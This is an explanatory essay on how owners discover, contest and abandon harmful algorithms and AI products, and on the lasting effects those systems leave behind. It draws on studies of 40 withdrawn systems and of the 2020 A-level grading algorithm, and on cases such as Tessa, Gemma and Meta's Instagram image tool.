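They divide the process into six phases, which can overlap, repeat or be missing. The first is discovery, when people learn that a system exists or that it does harm. In Pittsburgh, a public report revealed an algorithm for directing police patrols that the city had been trying out for over a year. The second phase is diagnosis, when critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm would change the home care of 1,200 patients.

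Critics then try to reach a wider audience, which Johnson and colleagues call dissemination. Oregon's child welfare agency decided to drop a screening algorithm two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about it. In the dialogue phase, the owner has to answer its critics. When an Instagram user described harmful advice from Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, a vice president of the association accused her of lying. After other users expressed outrage, the vice president deleted and retracted the comment. The association later abandoned Tessa.

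In the fifth phase, the decision, the owner repairs the system, leaves it alone or abandons it, or a court or legislature bans it. Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice, though few publicly explained why. Forcing an owner to stop through legal action took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they reached a settlement. The last phase, death, covers what happens after the system is gone.

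Johnson and colleagues found seven factors that affected whether and how quickly an owner gave up a system:

- Consumer products fell sooner than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them.
- Stand-alone products such as chatbots were easier to abandon than systems on which other processes depended.
- Press coverage and viral posts sped up the owner's response.
- Independent tests were very effective where outsiders could get access to the system.
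- Owners who announced their plans early sometimes dropped them before anyone was hurt.
- Critics could campaign more effectively when the owner had stated the system's purpose clearly, such as raising rents.
- New laws that banned a type of system worked faster than lawsuits under older laws.

The first two factors help explain why chatbots appear so often among the famous withdrawals. They also suggest that those withdrawals are weak evidence that a company is careful, since any company can easily abandon a stand-alone chatbot. A government agency would find it much harder to drop an algorithm that its whole benefits system depends on. When courts ruled against such algorithms, officials had to quickly find another way to allocate care.

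Publicity makes both careful and careless owners more likely to abandon an AI product. With 40 selected cases, Johnson and colleagues could not separate the effect of publicity from that of the seriousness of the harm that attracted it. They also had only public documents, so their timelines may omit shareholder pressure or disappointing sales that influenced some decisions.

An abandoned system can also return elsewhere. PredPol, which sold software that predicted where crimes would occur, renamed itself Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software. SoundThinking, another supplier of police technology, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and still maintains versions of its algorithms. Los Angeles could stop using the software itself but had no power over the supplier's contracts with other cities.

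### Decisions that outlast the algorithm

Most owners who abandoned a system already in use did not revisit the decisions it had made. As far as Johnson and colleagues could find, nobody rescreened rejected job applications or reopened closed child welfare investigations. Most owners did not pay for the harm either.

Most of the exceptions involved governments. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to families whom an algorithm had falsely accused of benefits fraud. Idaho agreed to keep paying for people's original level of home care. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care an algorithm had cut, but hundreds of others in the same position received nothing. None of the 40 owners had made amends for non-material harm, such as humiliation or distress. Some remedies may come later. Lee Luda was one of the 40 systems, and the year after the study appeared, a Seoul court awarded damages to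 some of the people whose messages had gone into it.

The exam boards that award A-levels, the British school-leaving qualification, cancelled an algorithm's decisions worldwide, going further than almost any other owner, but the algorithm continued to affect students' grades. *The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) examines what happened in Bangladesh, where many students take these exams to get into university. The researchers interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers, most of them twice.

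The boards had cancelled the June 2020 exams because of the pandemic and decided to calculate grades instead. Teachers had to estimate each student's grade in each subject and then rank the students, with no ties allowed. An algorithm adjusted the estimates using the ranking and the school's past results. The boards did not explain this procedure until about the end of July, more than a month after teachers had submitted their estimates.

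The results came out on 11 August and led to protests in many countries. Six days later, the boards withdrew the adjusted grades and promised that no student would receive a grade below their teacher's estimate. After the withdrawal, all 33 students in the study had the same grades as before or better ones.

But nobody regraded the students, and the teachers had made their estimates with the compulsory ranking in mind. Suppose two students equally deserve an A. A teacher who has to rank one above the other may give the second a B to make the order look reasonable. Once the algorithm is gone, the second student gets the teacher's estimate, which is still a B. One teacher told Ehsan and colleagues that "the ghost of the algorithm is still there", and all the teachers said they would have graded differently if they had not had to rank their students.

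Ehsan and colleagues call such lasting effects the "algorithmic imprint". The term covers the data and working practices that people set up for an algorithm, as well as its effects on relationships and mental health. On the day of the results, one teacher with more than 20 years' experience had 83 missed calls in two hours, many from students who blamed their teacher for grades that the boards had calculated. Many students later apologised. The boards did not pay teachers for the extra work.

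In the second round of interviews, Ehsan and colleagues explained the idea of an imprint before asking people to reflect on it, which may have encouraged interviewees to find one. Nobody compared the teachers' estimates with grades given without a ranking, so how many grades the ranking changed, and by how much, is unknown. The mechanism is still convincing, because the boards kept a number that teachers had produced under the algorithm's rules.

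The same reasoning applies to AI companies, though their products usually leave different things behind. Character.AI kept minors' chats after its ban, and OpenAI left the withdrawn GPT-4o's advice in people's accounts. Each company could have dealt with what remained, as the exam boards could have by asking teachers for new grades without a ranking. That takes more work than switching a system off, and the public is less likely to notice if a company skips it.

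### Gemma and Meta's Instagram tool

A company can also withdraw a product exactly as announced and still leave most of it available. In 2025 Google removed its open-weight Gemma models from AI Studio, its website for testing models, after Gemma generated false allegations against US senator Marsha Blackburn. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, and anyone could still download the weights.

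Removing Gemma only from the website was defensible. Someone who types a question about a senator into a website is more likely to believe the answer than a developer who is testing a model and knows that it makes things up. The removal therefore protected the people Gemma was most likely to mislead, without breaking other companies' software.

For Blackburn, however, the withdrawal removed only one of several ways to get the same false story. It did not change the weights, so whatever tendency had produced the allegations remained in every copy. Google could also have blocked the programming interface, taken down its own download pages and released a corrected version, but none of this would have changed the copies people already had. The withdrawal is also weak evidence of care, because Google probably gave up little by making it. The developers for whom it publishes such models kept their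 access.

In July 2026 Meta withdrew an image tool that used people's public Instagram photos, only days after launching it. Johnson and colleagues found that new consumer features like this one are the easiest products to abandon, because users can see what they do and little else depends on them yet. The quick withdrawal limited how many pictures people could make, but it could not remove those already saved or shared, and it did not make the original photos private.

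| | What ended | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma | Use through AI Studio | Developers' access, the downloadable weights and all existing copies |
| Meta's image tool | New pictures made with the tool | Any pictures that people had saved, and the public photos |

Recalls of physical products work differently from withdrawals of AI products. Xiao and colleagues count among product recalls Tesla's recall of about 50,000 vehicles, in which it dropped a driving mode called "Assertive" after regulators raised safety concerns. A carmaker can find most of its cars through registration records, and once it has repaired a car, the fault in that car is gone. Google has no such register of everyone who holds a copy of Gemma. Pictures made with Meta's tool could do harm without any further use of the tool, and the people in them might never have used it, so Meta could not have worked out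 whom to contact even from a complete list of users.
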